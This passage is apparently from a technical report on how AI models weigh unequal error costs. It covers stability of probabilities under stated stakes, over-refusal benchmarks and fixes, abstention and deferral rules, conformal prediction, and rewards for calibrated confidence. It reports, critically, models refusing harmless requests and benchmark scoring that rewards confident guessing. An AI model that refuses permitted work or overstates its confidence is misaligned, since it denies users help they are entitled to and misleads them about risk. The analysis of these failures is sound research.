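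The signed difference between a model's stated probabilities for the same case under opposite stakes would settle the question. This is its probability when misses are ten times as bad as false alarms, minus its probability when false alarms are ten times as bad as misses. The calculation would use only the framings without prices, and the experiment produced the answers needed for it.

### What fine-tuning repaired

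Yamin and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the models, that is, trained them further on a modest set of examples. Each example's target was the model's own earlier probability and the action that minimizes expected loss at that probability. Some models learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write out the calculation. To test whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers left five of the 20 subject areas out of training entirely, as well as two of the eight framings in each run.

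Training on final answers reduced contradictions for every model in every comparison, and the improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new framings. When training left out both framings of a similar type, contradictions remained in 16% to 43% of decisions. Training on written calculations brought contradictions below 2% for three of the larger models on familiar framings. On unfamiliar types of framing, however, three models did worse than they had with only a prompt to reason and no training.

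The stated probabilities showed the reverse pattern. Training on final answers cut the excess distortion to between 2 and 12 points. New framings added at most 2 points, but new subjects doubled or tripled the distortion. A model that a hospital fine-tuned on loan and marketing decisions might therefore handle the costs correctly but still shift its probabilities when the costs appeared.

This training makes a belief stable, but not necessarily accurate. A model that had put the flagged cases at 60% would learn to keep stating 60% whatever the costs, even if that estimate was wrong. The researchers also trained models in the separate skill of noticing when a cost is missing.

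### Training a model to read threats into events

Some models tend to raise false alarms even when nobody has mentioned stakes. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models computer logs from 51 scenarios, 36 of which contained an attack. The models did well at spotting stolen data, but on the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack. They tended to justify these false alarms by citing unusual file or program names and large volumes of activity, which suggests they overrated weak evidence. But the researchers collected verdicts rather than probabilities, so a low threshold for reporting an attack could also explain the results. Three of the four tasks also asked the models to find a particular kind of attack, which may have made them more suspicious.

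Training can make a model read a situation as threatening. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used a language model to help write 1,000 everyday situations, such as a neighbor looking at your house. Each had four possible responses, two healthy and two suspicious, and the researchers fine-tuned models to pick a suspicious one. The models only had to output the number of the chosen response, so the training never included writing suspicious explanations.

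Milano and Marocco then tested the models on other ambiguous events, such as people talking quietly nearby. The suspicious version of Llama-3-8B gave persecutory interpretations an average probability of 89%, compared with 18% for the baseline. This raises the odds by a factor of about 37, similar in size to the factor of 49 that balancing the classes produces in the warning system. The resemblance makes sense, because training that rewards only suspicion treats the threat as always real.

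However, the researchers had fine-tuned the baseline model to choose the healthy responses, so the gap combines the effects of training in both directions. Control experiments with a second model, Qwen-2.5-14B, give a better idea of how much suspicion itself contributed. The figures are the probability each version gave to paranoid answers on a standard questionnaire.

| What the training rewarded | Probability of paranoid answers |
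|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 15% |
| Withdrawn, depressed responses | 26% |
| Random responses | 36% |
| Negative responses of any kind | 66% |
| Suspicious responses | 92% |

General negativity accounts for much of the increase, and suspicion adds another 26 points. The 15% figure may also be unusually low, since even random training produced a figure more than twice as high.

These percentages compare the probabilities of the listed answers only, so they are not estimates of risk in the usual sense, and nobody can check how often such neighbors are really spying. The study also rewarded suspicion every time, which is far more extreme than giving extra weight to misses. A security company that fine-tuned a model only on confirmed attacks would come close to these conditions. The study shows that rewarding only a model's actions can change how it interprets new events, so it is worth testing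 for the same effect after milder training.

### How models read ambiguous social situations

Ordinary models do not seem to share this suspicion of other people. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 604 short accounts in which someone's behavior toward the narrator could be friendly or unfriendly, and asked eight models to explain it. About half of the explanations were neutral, 30% were negative and 18% were positive. "Negative" covered any distress or bad circumstances, including the other person's own troubles. When the explanation concerned that person's attitude to the narrator, the pattern reversed, with 18% positive and 10% negative. Two models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, leaned slightly negative here.

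The researchers also added a sentence or two in which the narrator described symptoms of depression or social anxiety. Mentioning depression raised the share of negative explanations to 39%, but explanations of the other person's attitude became a little more favorable. The models seem to have described a bleaker situation while reassuring the narrator about the other person's attitude.

Repeated questions made the models more certain. The narrator asked three more times about the same event, adding no facts, and ended by asking for a clear answer. Fong and colleagues scored how strongly each reply endorsed a favorable or unfavorable view of the other person's attitude, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the narrator mentioned no symptoms, the average rose from 4 to 18. The models were also more certain at the end of the conversation than when they received the same final request without the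 earlier exchanges, so the conversation itself must have added certainty. The shift was toward reassurance, which risks missing a real negative attitude. The accounts have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the models' first readings were too favorable or too harsh.

### Refusing harmless requests

When a chatbot screens requests for harm, a needless refusal is a false alarm, which researchers call *over-refusal*, and helping someone do harm is a miss. Safety training usually treats the miss as much worse. If training counts a harmful answer as 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A model that correctly puts the chance of harm at 5% should then refuse, even though 19 out of 20 people it turns away meant no harm.

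If training never penalizes needless refusals, a model does best by refusing everything, just as staff do best by flagging everything when their manager penalizes only misses. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward safe responses to harmful prompts, and a flat refusal is always safe. To keep the model from refusing everything, they mix in harmless prompts that reward helpfulness. The mix of prompts and the size of the two rewards together determine how heavily training penalizes a needless refusal relative to an unsafe answer, whether or not the designer calculates that ratio.

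If training changed only the threshold, models that refused more harmful requests would also refuse more harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this pattern from OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Across 32 models, safety and over-refusal rose together.

Current models have nearly stopped refusing the easier test prompts. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of harmless prompts to six models in August 2026 and counted a response as a refusal only when two other models agreed that it was one. XSTest is an older set of 250 handwritten prompts, and FalseReject is newer and harder.

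| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard prompts | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The table covers only refusals that the models wrote. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that can stop a request before Opus 5 answers it, and this blocked another 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. If those are counted, Opus 5 goes from the lowest refusal rate of the six models on that test to the third highest. Retraining the model would not remove these refusals, because the classifier has its own estimate of risk and its own threshold.

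The opening words of a reply can also be misleading. Software that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" classified 33% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals across all of Jordan's prompts, including the harmful ones, while the two judges put the figure at 21%. The model often opened with a refusal and then answered, so the opening suggested more alarm than the model acted on.

Models refuse much more often on these tests than in ordinary use, because the test writers chose prompts that look dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal, so the rate of needless refusals is probably lower.

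Specialists can fare much worse. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design, grouped in threes that differed mainly in whether the protein came from a human, a dangerous microbe, or a tightly controlled microbe or toxin. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. Three models failed to refuse even a separate set of requests that the researchers thought every model should refuse.

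Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at distinguishing risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with *Youden's J*, the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the riskiest requests, so the drop came from extra false alarms. Even the riskiest group included legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, so a high J shows that a model responds to the level of risk but not that each refusal was right.

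Audio models also refuse many harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Gemini-2.5 refused an average of 66% of harmless spoken requests and Qwen3-Omni 49%. Newer versions of a model do not always refuse less. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested prompts that specified a person's social background and found that needless refusals fell in later Llama and Qwen models but rose in Gemma 2. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model refused 13% of requests to judge offensiveness.

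### Suspicion of the user or a low threshold

A model can refuse because it has a wrong belief about the user or because its threshold for refusing is low. Suppose 2% of the people who ask a certain question intend harm. One model estimates the chance at 2% and treats a harmful answer as 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, so its threshold is about 1% and it refuses. Another estimates the chance at 40% and treats a harmful answer as only twice as bad, so its threshold is about 33% and it also refuses. People may reasonably disagree about how the first model weighs the two errors, but the second model overestimates the share of users who intend harm by a factor of 20.

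Both models would be more willing to answer if there were evidence that the user is harmless or if the question were less dangerous. Stated probabilities would distinguish the models, as with the two operators of the warning system, but the refusal tests above did not collect any. The true rate of harmful intent is also hard to establish, because users' intentions rarely become known.

Some experiments give indirect evidence that refusals depend partly on what a model takes the situation to be. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two versions of a question about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the technical-sounding version and refused the blunter one, although both asked for the same information. The answer could do the same harm in either case, so a fixed cost ratio can't explain the difference. The wording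 probably changed how the model judged the user's intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) similarly reports that minor paraphrases can reverse a model's behavior. In AOR-Bench, adding a written description of the background lowered every model's average refusal rate.

A model may also refuse a request that it does not classify as harmful. Jordan cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that language models represent refusal and harmfulness separately inside the model. If the two are separate, training can make a model refuse more often without changing its assessment of the request, which is closer to changing a threshold than changing a belief.

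### What reduced needless refusals

Part of the problem is how developers write training examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with suitable replies. The usual reply opens with a stock refusal and then gives a reason. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on such replies refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, apparently because the phrase "blow up" resembled dangerous requests in its training data.

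Removing the stock refusal and keeping only the reason raised the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that Llama answered from 40% to 65%. Reasons that named the specific request raised it to 75%. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2% to 4% on one test set and from 2% to 5% on another. The same change raised the share of harmless requests that Mistral-7B answered from 52% to 84%, but the share of harmful requests it answered also rose, from 1% to 6% on the first set and from 0% to 8% on the second.

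Some of Mistral's gain may therefore have come from a higher threshold for refusing. Whether fewer needless refusals justify more harmful answers depends on how common harmful requests are. If half of all requests were harmful, the change would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were less than about 4 to 6 times as bad as a needless refusal. If 1% were harmful, the limit would be roughly 400 to 600 times, though most harmless requests in real use look less suspicious than the ones tested and would gain less from the change.

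Kim and Kumar changed the reward instead. They argue that models often settle on a refusal early and then use their reasoning only to confirm it. Their method rewards a small model for exploring harmful interpretations of a harmful prompt in its reasoning, and separately for giving a safe final answer. This is meant to help the model recognize when an ambiguous prompt has a harmless meaning. Their model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on the safety and helpfulness of its answers. The measure is a quadratic mean, which favors models that do much better on one part than the other. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71, so the two error rates are more informative.

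Yuan and colleagues describe *safe-completion* training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 as part of a move away from having models either answer or refuse. The method scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores. A detailed but dangerous reply might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a general answer without the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore needs to guess less about what the user intends, because it can often give a reply that would be safe whatever the intent.

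The researchers compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends and about as safe on the rest. Across their experiments, safe-completion training also made models substantially more helpful, though they scored helpfulness only for replies they had judged safe.

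This approach still disadvantages harmless users. GPT-5 withheld the fireworks details even in the technical version that o3 had answered, and instead offered general safety advice and places to look. A professional who needed the figures would have to get them elsewhere. The false alarm is milder and no longer depends on suspecting the particular user, but it now applies to everyone who asks.

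## Abstention: when a model should decline to decide

A safe completion gives a chatbot an option between answering a doubtful request in full and refusing it. A warning system can also have a middle option, which is to *abstain*, or decline to decide and pass the case to a person or a further test. Each review takes time or money, so a designer has to work out when abstaining is worthwhile.

### Chow's rule

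In 1970 C. K. Chow derived the best policy for a classifier that may decline to decide, and his rule extends easily to unequal error costs. Write c_R for the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. If a case is a real threat with probability p, the expected losses are

- hold: p × c_FN
- alarm: (1 − p) × c_FP
- review: c_R

Let p be the probability that an alarm is warranted, and let c_R, c_FN and c_FP be the losses from a review, a miss and a false alarm. Holding off is at least as good as a review when p ≤ c_R/c_FN, and raising the alarm is at least as good as a review when p ≥ 1 − c_R/c_FP. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 10 and a review 0.5, the system should hold off when p is below 5%, raise the alarm when it is above 50%, and refer every case in between for review.

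The warning system's flagged cases, which carry a 9.3% risk, therefore go to review. Reviewing all 1,080 of them gives a total loss of 540 units, compared with 980 for raising the alarm and 1,000 for holding. The other cases carry a 1.1% risk, which is too low to justify a review at a loss of 0.5 units per case.

| Cost of a review | Hold below | Alarm above | Flagged cases (9.3%) | Other cases (1.1%) |
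|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 95% | Review | Review |
| 0.5 | 5% | 50% | Review | Hold |
| 0.9 | 9% | 10% | Review | Hold |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | Alarm | Hold |

As reviews get more expensive, the two thresholds move together. They meet when

c_R = (c_FP × c_FN) / (c_FP + c_FN),

which is 10/11, or about 0.91, with these costs. Above that price abstention never pays. The figure is the expected loss at the ordinary 9.1% threshold, where holding and raising the alarm are equally bad and a review can save the most.

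A very small penalty for review has the opposite effect. Holding on a case without the sign loses 0.11 units on average, so if the review penalty is lower than that, the system should refer all 10,000 cases. If the designer forgets to set a penalty, the system should refer any case that isn't certain. This may be why some language models nearly always deferred in diagnostic tasks that had no penalty for deferring.

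Abstention is also useful when the probability is unknown. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule doesn't require an exact probability, only knowledge of which range it falls in. Even when the evidence is consistent with two ranges, the expected loss from a reliable review doesn't depend on p. At the new site, where a flagged case has a risk of anywhere from 2.5% to 21%, the worst expected loss is 0.5 from a review, 0.98 from an alarm and 2.1 from holding. The review is the best choice under both maxmin and minimax regret.

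### How an inflated score skips the review

Chow's rule works badly when the probabilities are wrong. The model trained on balanced data gives the flagged cases a probability of 83% and the others 36%. With thresholds of 5% and 50%, it raises the alarm on every flagged case without a review and refers the 8,920 cases on which it should hold. It refers more than eight times as many cases for review as a calibrated model does, and its total loss is 5,440 units, compared with 1,540 for the calibrated model.

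A model that understates risk can also skip the review. If it gave each flagged case a 3% chance of being a real threat, it would hold on all of them, and nobody would check the 100 real threats among them.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed using a separate threshold for each class. For the balanced model, whose odds are 49 times too high, the right thresholds are 72% and 98%. With these thresholds, the flagged cases would go back to review, but only someone who knew the odds were inflated would think to use them.

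### Uncertain facts, unfamiliar inputs and missing costs

Chow's rule deals with cases where the facts are uncertain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls abstention in such cases *ambiguity rejection*. More training data often won't help, because real threats and harmless cases may look identical in everything the model can observe, or the model may be too simple to learn the true pattern.

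*Novelty rejection* means abstaining on inputs that differ greatly from the training data, for example because a sensor has broken or an attacker has built an input to deceive the model. A model can assign a 1% risk to an input unlike anything in its training data, and Chow's rule would then not abstain. Catching such cases requires a separate check that compares the input with the training data, which can run before the model makes any prediction.

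A model may also lack information about how bad each kind of error would be for the people affected. An expert who re-examines the evidence still can't decide such a case without that information. A rough estimate is sometimes enough: a user who knows only that a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm should raise the alarm on the flagged cases if no review is available.

Each reason for abstaining calls for a different response. An ambiguous case needs another test, and an unfamiliar one needs someone who knows that kind of case. If the model doesn't know how bad each kind of error would be, it needs to ask the user. *EARS* (2026), which deals with systems that divide work among several models, argues that an abstaining model should report why it stopped and what could happen next.

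### Risk and coverage

Research on *selective classification* measures abstention by *coverage*, the share of cases the model decides, and *selective risk*, the share of those decisions that are wrong. If the warning system refers the flagged cases and holds on the rest, its coverage is 89.2% and its selective risk is 1.1%. If it holds on everything, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 2%.

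Neither coverage nor selective risk is informative alone, because a model can usually lower its risk by deciding fewer cases, and one that always abstains makes no errors. Selective risk also counts misses and false alarms equally. All the errors in the 1.1% selective risk are misses, and they make up half of the real threats. At a loss of 10 units per miss, they account for 1,000 of the 1,540 units the system loses.

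### Deferring to a person who makes mistakes

Real reviewers make errors. Suppose a reviewer misses a share m of real threats and raises the alarm on a share f of harmless cases. The expected loss from a review is then

c_R + p × m × c_FN + (1 − p) × f × c_FP.

If a reviewer misses 20% of threats and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless cases, the total for the flagged cases rises from 540 units to 838, which is still better than the 980 from raising the alarm on all of them. If the reviewer misses more than 34% of the threats, raising the alarm on every flagged case is better than reviewing them.

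These errors also narrow the range of risk in which the model should abstain, from 5% to 50% with a perfect reviewer to only 7.4% to 13.8% with this one. At a risk of 30%, for example, raising the alarm is better than sending the case to the reviewer, who would miss a real threat 20% of the time.

A reviewer's error rates can also vary from case to case. A radiologist may read one type of scan better than the model and another type worse. *Learning to defer* trains a model on both the expert's decisions and the true outcomes, so that it hands over the cases where the expert is likely to do better. The model's confidence isn't enough for this, because a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the person. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns against always deferring to people, whose answers may be wrong or expensive.

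A team's error count changes in jumps, so gradual training can't reduce it directly. Designers use a smooth substitute, and *Who Should Predict?* (2023) gives the usual test for such a substitute. A substitute loss is *consistent* if minimizing it, with no restriction on the model, also minimizes the loss the designer cares about. Mozannar and Sontag proposed the first consistent loss for this problem in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The guarantee is weaker for real models because they are restricted. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), later work showed that the early losses can fail to find an error-free division of labor even when one is available to the model.

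### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible labels. In the warning system, the set can contain "threat", "harmless", both or neither. A simple policy is to act when the set has exactly one label and refer the case otherwise.

The method needs n past cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. Each gets a score, equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. The designer chooses an error rate α, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. The set for a new case includes every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. The guarantee is

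P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because a new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the old scores. This requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, but it doesn't require the model to be calibrated. A change of site or base rate can break exchangeability.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even if the system misses every threat. With a 95% target, the warning system's cutoff is 0.093, the score of a harmless case with the sign. Every set then contains only "harmless", so the system never raises an alarm or asks for a review. The sets are still right for 98% of cases, although they are wrong for every real threat.

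*Class-conditional* (or Mondrian) conformal prediction avoids this by calculating a separate cutoff for each outcome, which guarantees the target coverage among threats and among harmless cases but doesn't account for losses. Half of the real threats lack the sign, so covering 95% of threats requires including "threat" in every set. "Harmless" is also in every set, because a tenth of harmless cases have the sign. The system therefore refers all 10,000 cases and loses 5,000 units, compared with 1,540 under Chow's rule.

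Some conformal methods for language models limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, but not the error rate among the questions the system chooses to answer. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong satisfies a 5% limit.

### A benchmark with unequal costs

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, July 2026) reports tests of these methods with seven kinds of model on 15 datasets, including card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions. The tests weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With a 90% coverage target, the ordinary method's sets contained the true label for an average of only 30.5% of rare-class cases, compared with 92.2% for the class-conditional method. On the truck data, where failures made up 1.7% of cases, the class-conditional method raised coverage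 of failures from under 1% to 89.8% with gradient boosting.

The evidence on costs is much weaker. At a review cost of 0.5, Singh and colleagues report an average loss of 0.313 per case for their abstaining system and 0.510 for a cost-based threshold without abstention. Elsewhere they report that the abstaining system referred 71.9% of cases. Those reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case, so the 0.313 must come from a different setting or leave something out. They also give a second figure for the threshold, 0.340. Adding the review costs to the abstaining system's reported error costs gives 0.381, which would make it worse than the threshold at 0.340.

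Singh and colleagues also find that as a miss goes from 5 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the highest penalty at which review is still worthwhile rises from 0.82 to 4.35. Under Chow's rule, this limit can never exceed 1, because raising the alarm instead loses at most 1, the penalty for a false alarm. A figure of 4.35 suggests that the plain threshold used poorly calibrated probabilities and missed many threats that a better-calibrated model would have caught.

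The system refers a case when its set is empty, which Singh and colleagues treat as a sign of an unfamiliar input. But with two outcomes and this score, the set depends only on the model's predicted probability. If the model assigns a high probability to one outcome for an unfamiliar input, the set can still contain a single label, and the system will act on that label.

### Making "I don't know" worth saying

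Language models can abstain by saying "I don't know", but most tests give them no reason to. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, guessing is never worse than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with invented facts.

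They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. If the model is right with probability p, answering scores

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Stating the threshold matters because a single model can then do well at every level of caution, and a tester can check whether it abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call this an "open rubric" and propose adding it to existing benchmarks, since specialized tests of hallucination rarely reach the leaderboards.

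A good scoring rule doesn't guarantee successful training. In reinforcement learning, a model typically tries a question several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the model abstains every time, all the attempts earn the same reward and it learns nothing from comparing them. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, saw this happen with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback. In a maze task, models trained with standard methods used the fallback every time when c was 0.3 or more, and almost never when it was 0.1.

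Arora and colleagues instead maximized

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)).

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting of a 4-billion-parameter model cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points.

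These figures imply that at most two-thirds of the model's answers were right. With c at 0.8, the model should have answered only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right. Overconfidence on hard problems could explain the gap, but so could the new objective, which makes training more stable but leads to some guessing. For a question the model would get right half the time, the new objective is highest when the model tries 40% of the time, while the plain reward is highest when it never tries.

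A separate component can also decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained one to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model. Compared with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence, it raised coverage on trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the component, which was trained and calibrated only on the first set, beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstains.

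Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with inconclusive results. They point out the reverse of the maze problem, in which the model answers on every attempt, so a harsher scoring rule lowers all the rewards equally and doesn't change how they compare.

### Do current models abstain at the right times?

*PhantomBench* (2026) summarizes findings from AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable questions, that training for reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. Rewarding abstention may reverse this. Arora and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, but at its most cautious setting it scored 0.677 on AbstentionBench, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. The score combines the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of questions warranting abstention on which it abstained.

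*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. One version of the test included the right answer among the choices, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most.

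A small increase in abstention when the right choice is removed isn't always a fault. A model that can't identify the right answer has reason to abstain in both versions, and can't detect that the answer is missing. ChatGPT Astra abstained most often and had the best overall accuracy when appropriate abstentions counted as correct. The models that almost never abstained did worse because they still picked a wrong answer about nine times in ten when there was no right one. A model's abstention rate is weak evidence of whether it abstains on the right questions, since a high rate could also come from abstaining on questions it could answer correctly.

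### Noticing that a cost is missing

In the project that trained small models to keep their probabilities stable, Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models detect a missing cost. Half of the cases stated the costs of both errors. The rest left out the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss or both, in equal numbers. An irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes, replaced each missing cost so that prompt length wouldn't reveal the omission. The model had to state a probability, report which costs were missing and choose an action only if none were.

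When they had to answer directly, the six untrained models correctly identified the condition in 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%. The models must therefore have failed on many complete cases too, either by reporting a gap that wasn't there or by giving an unusable answer. Asking for reasoning or adding a worked example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87%.

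Fine-tuning on short answers raised the range to 85% to 99.7%. The same models did less well on the decisions themselves. On complete cases, 12% to 27% of their actions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Training on written reasoning didn't fix this, and models trained that way were usually worse at both tasks.

Yamin and colleagues then split the work between two models. The first checks for missing costs and stops if it finds any. Otherwise it passes the case to the second, which was trained only on complete cases and does the calculation. This *routed system* gave a fully correct response in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models, compared with 78% to 94% across all six for a single fine-tuned model. For the sixth, Gemma 4 E2B, the routed system scored within two points of the single model.

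In ordinary use, a model with this training might decline too often, because people who ask for advice rarely say how bad each kind of error would be. It could instead give the probability and the point at which its advice would change. For a flagged case with no review available, it could report a 9.3% risk and advise an alarm if a miss would be more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The user would then only have to judge whether that ratio is above or below ten.

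### Does abstention only move the alarm?

In the warning system, abstention does little more than pass the alarms to a reviewer, who receives the same 1,080 cases that would otherwise have set off alarms, 980 of them harmless. If the reviewer sees only the model's score, the review adds work but no information. Abstention helps when the reviewer can learn something new, for example by phoning a customer or examining a patient, and when doing so is less burdensome than responding to an alarm.

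It also requires enough reviewers. Singh and colleagues treat them as a queue, which grows without limit unless

(cases arriving × share referred) / (number of reviewers × cases each can handle) < 1.

If 10,000 cases arrive each day and a reviewer can handle 60, referring the flagged cases requires at least 19 reviewers. Referring 71.9% of cases, as in the benchmark, requires 120. Delays become severe well before reviewers are fully occupied. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer, the average wait is 9 times the length of a review when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and 19 times at 95%.

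This is a mathematical model, not an observation of real reviewers, and the benchmark assumes that their error rate stays fixed. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that tired reviewers may make more mistakes. The evidence on nurses and alerts also suggests that errors rise with workload, but it doesn't establish how fast.

Overloading reviewers can also lead to too few alarms, because a case that nobody reaches in time in effect gets no alarm. Suppose reviewers can check only 500 of the 1,080 flagged cases. The other 580 contain about 54 real threats, and leaving them in the queue loses about 537 units. Raising the alarm on all 580 loses about 526, so the choice hardly matters when a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 20 times as bad, leaving them would lose twice as much, and raising the alarm would be clearly better.

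Singh and colleagues suggest raising the permitted error rate when the queue fills up, which shortens the queue by letting the prediction sets omit more real threats. A designer who wants explicit losses can instead raise the penalty for a review in Chow's rule until the referrals fit the reviewers' capacity. Reviews then go to the cases where they reduce expected loss the most, and the remaining cases get whichever action has the lower expected loss.

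## Training models to report calibrated uncertainty

When reviewers can't check every referred case, they need to know which ones are most likely to be real. A user who has no reviewer needs the same information to decide alone. An *uncertainty report* gives this information as a probability ("9%"), a range ("between 2.5% and 21%"), a phrase ("unlikely") or a list of possible readings with a weight on each. Models are easiest to train to report a probability, because a scoring rule can compare it with the outcome. Training them to report a range is harder, since a model could avoid ever being wrong by always answering 0% to 100%.

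### Risk and confidence

A model can be uncertain about the world or about its own answer. Suppose it works out from the warning system's table that a flagged case has a 9.3% chance of being real. It can be 99% sure of that figure, and also 99% sure that a user with a cost ratio of 20 should raise the alarm. If it writes "alarm, 99% confidence", the user may think that the threat is 99% likely to be real.

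If the question is whthe threat is real, a model's confidence in its answer determines its estimate of the risk. The best answer for a flagged case is "no", which is right 90.7% of the time. If the model reports 99% confidence in that answer, its estimated risk is 1%, and a user with a cost ratio of 10 who trusts that estimate will miss all 100 real threats among the flagged cases. Overconfidence about rare threats therefore often leads to too little alarm, and it inflates the estimated risk only when the model answers "yes".

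### A reward that includes confidence

Developers train many language models with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Software checks the model's answer to each question and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is the same whether the model states 20% confidence or 100%, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used this method to train the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The model's average confidence on a competition test rose from about 88% to above 98%, and its overconfidence grew.

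Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for miscalibration. In their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)².

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50% confidence, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

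The penalty is the squared error, a proper scoring rule, so for any given answer the model does best to state its true chance of being right. But a model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The first term of the reward makes this unattractive. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

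When the model reports its confidence honestly, q = p and the expected reward is p². This rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for any answer with some chance of being right.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

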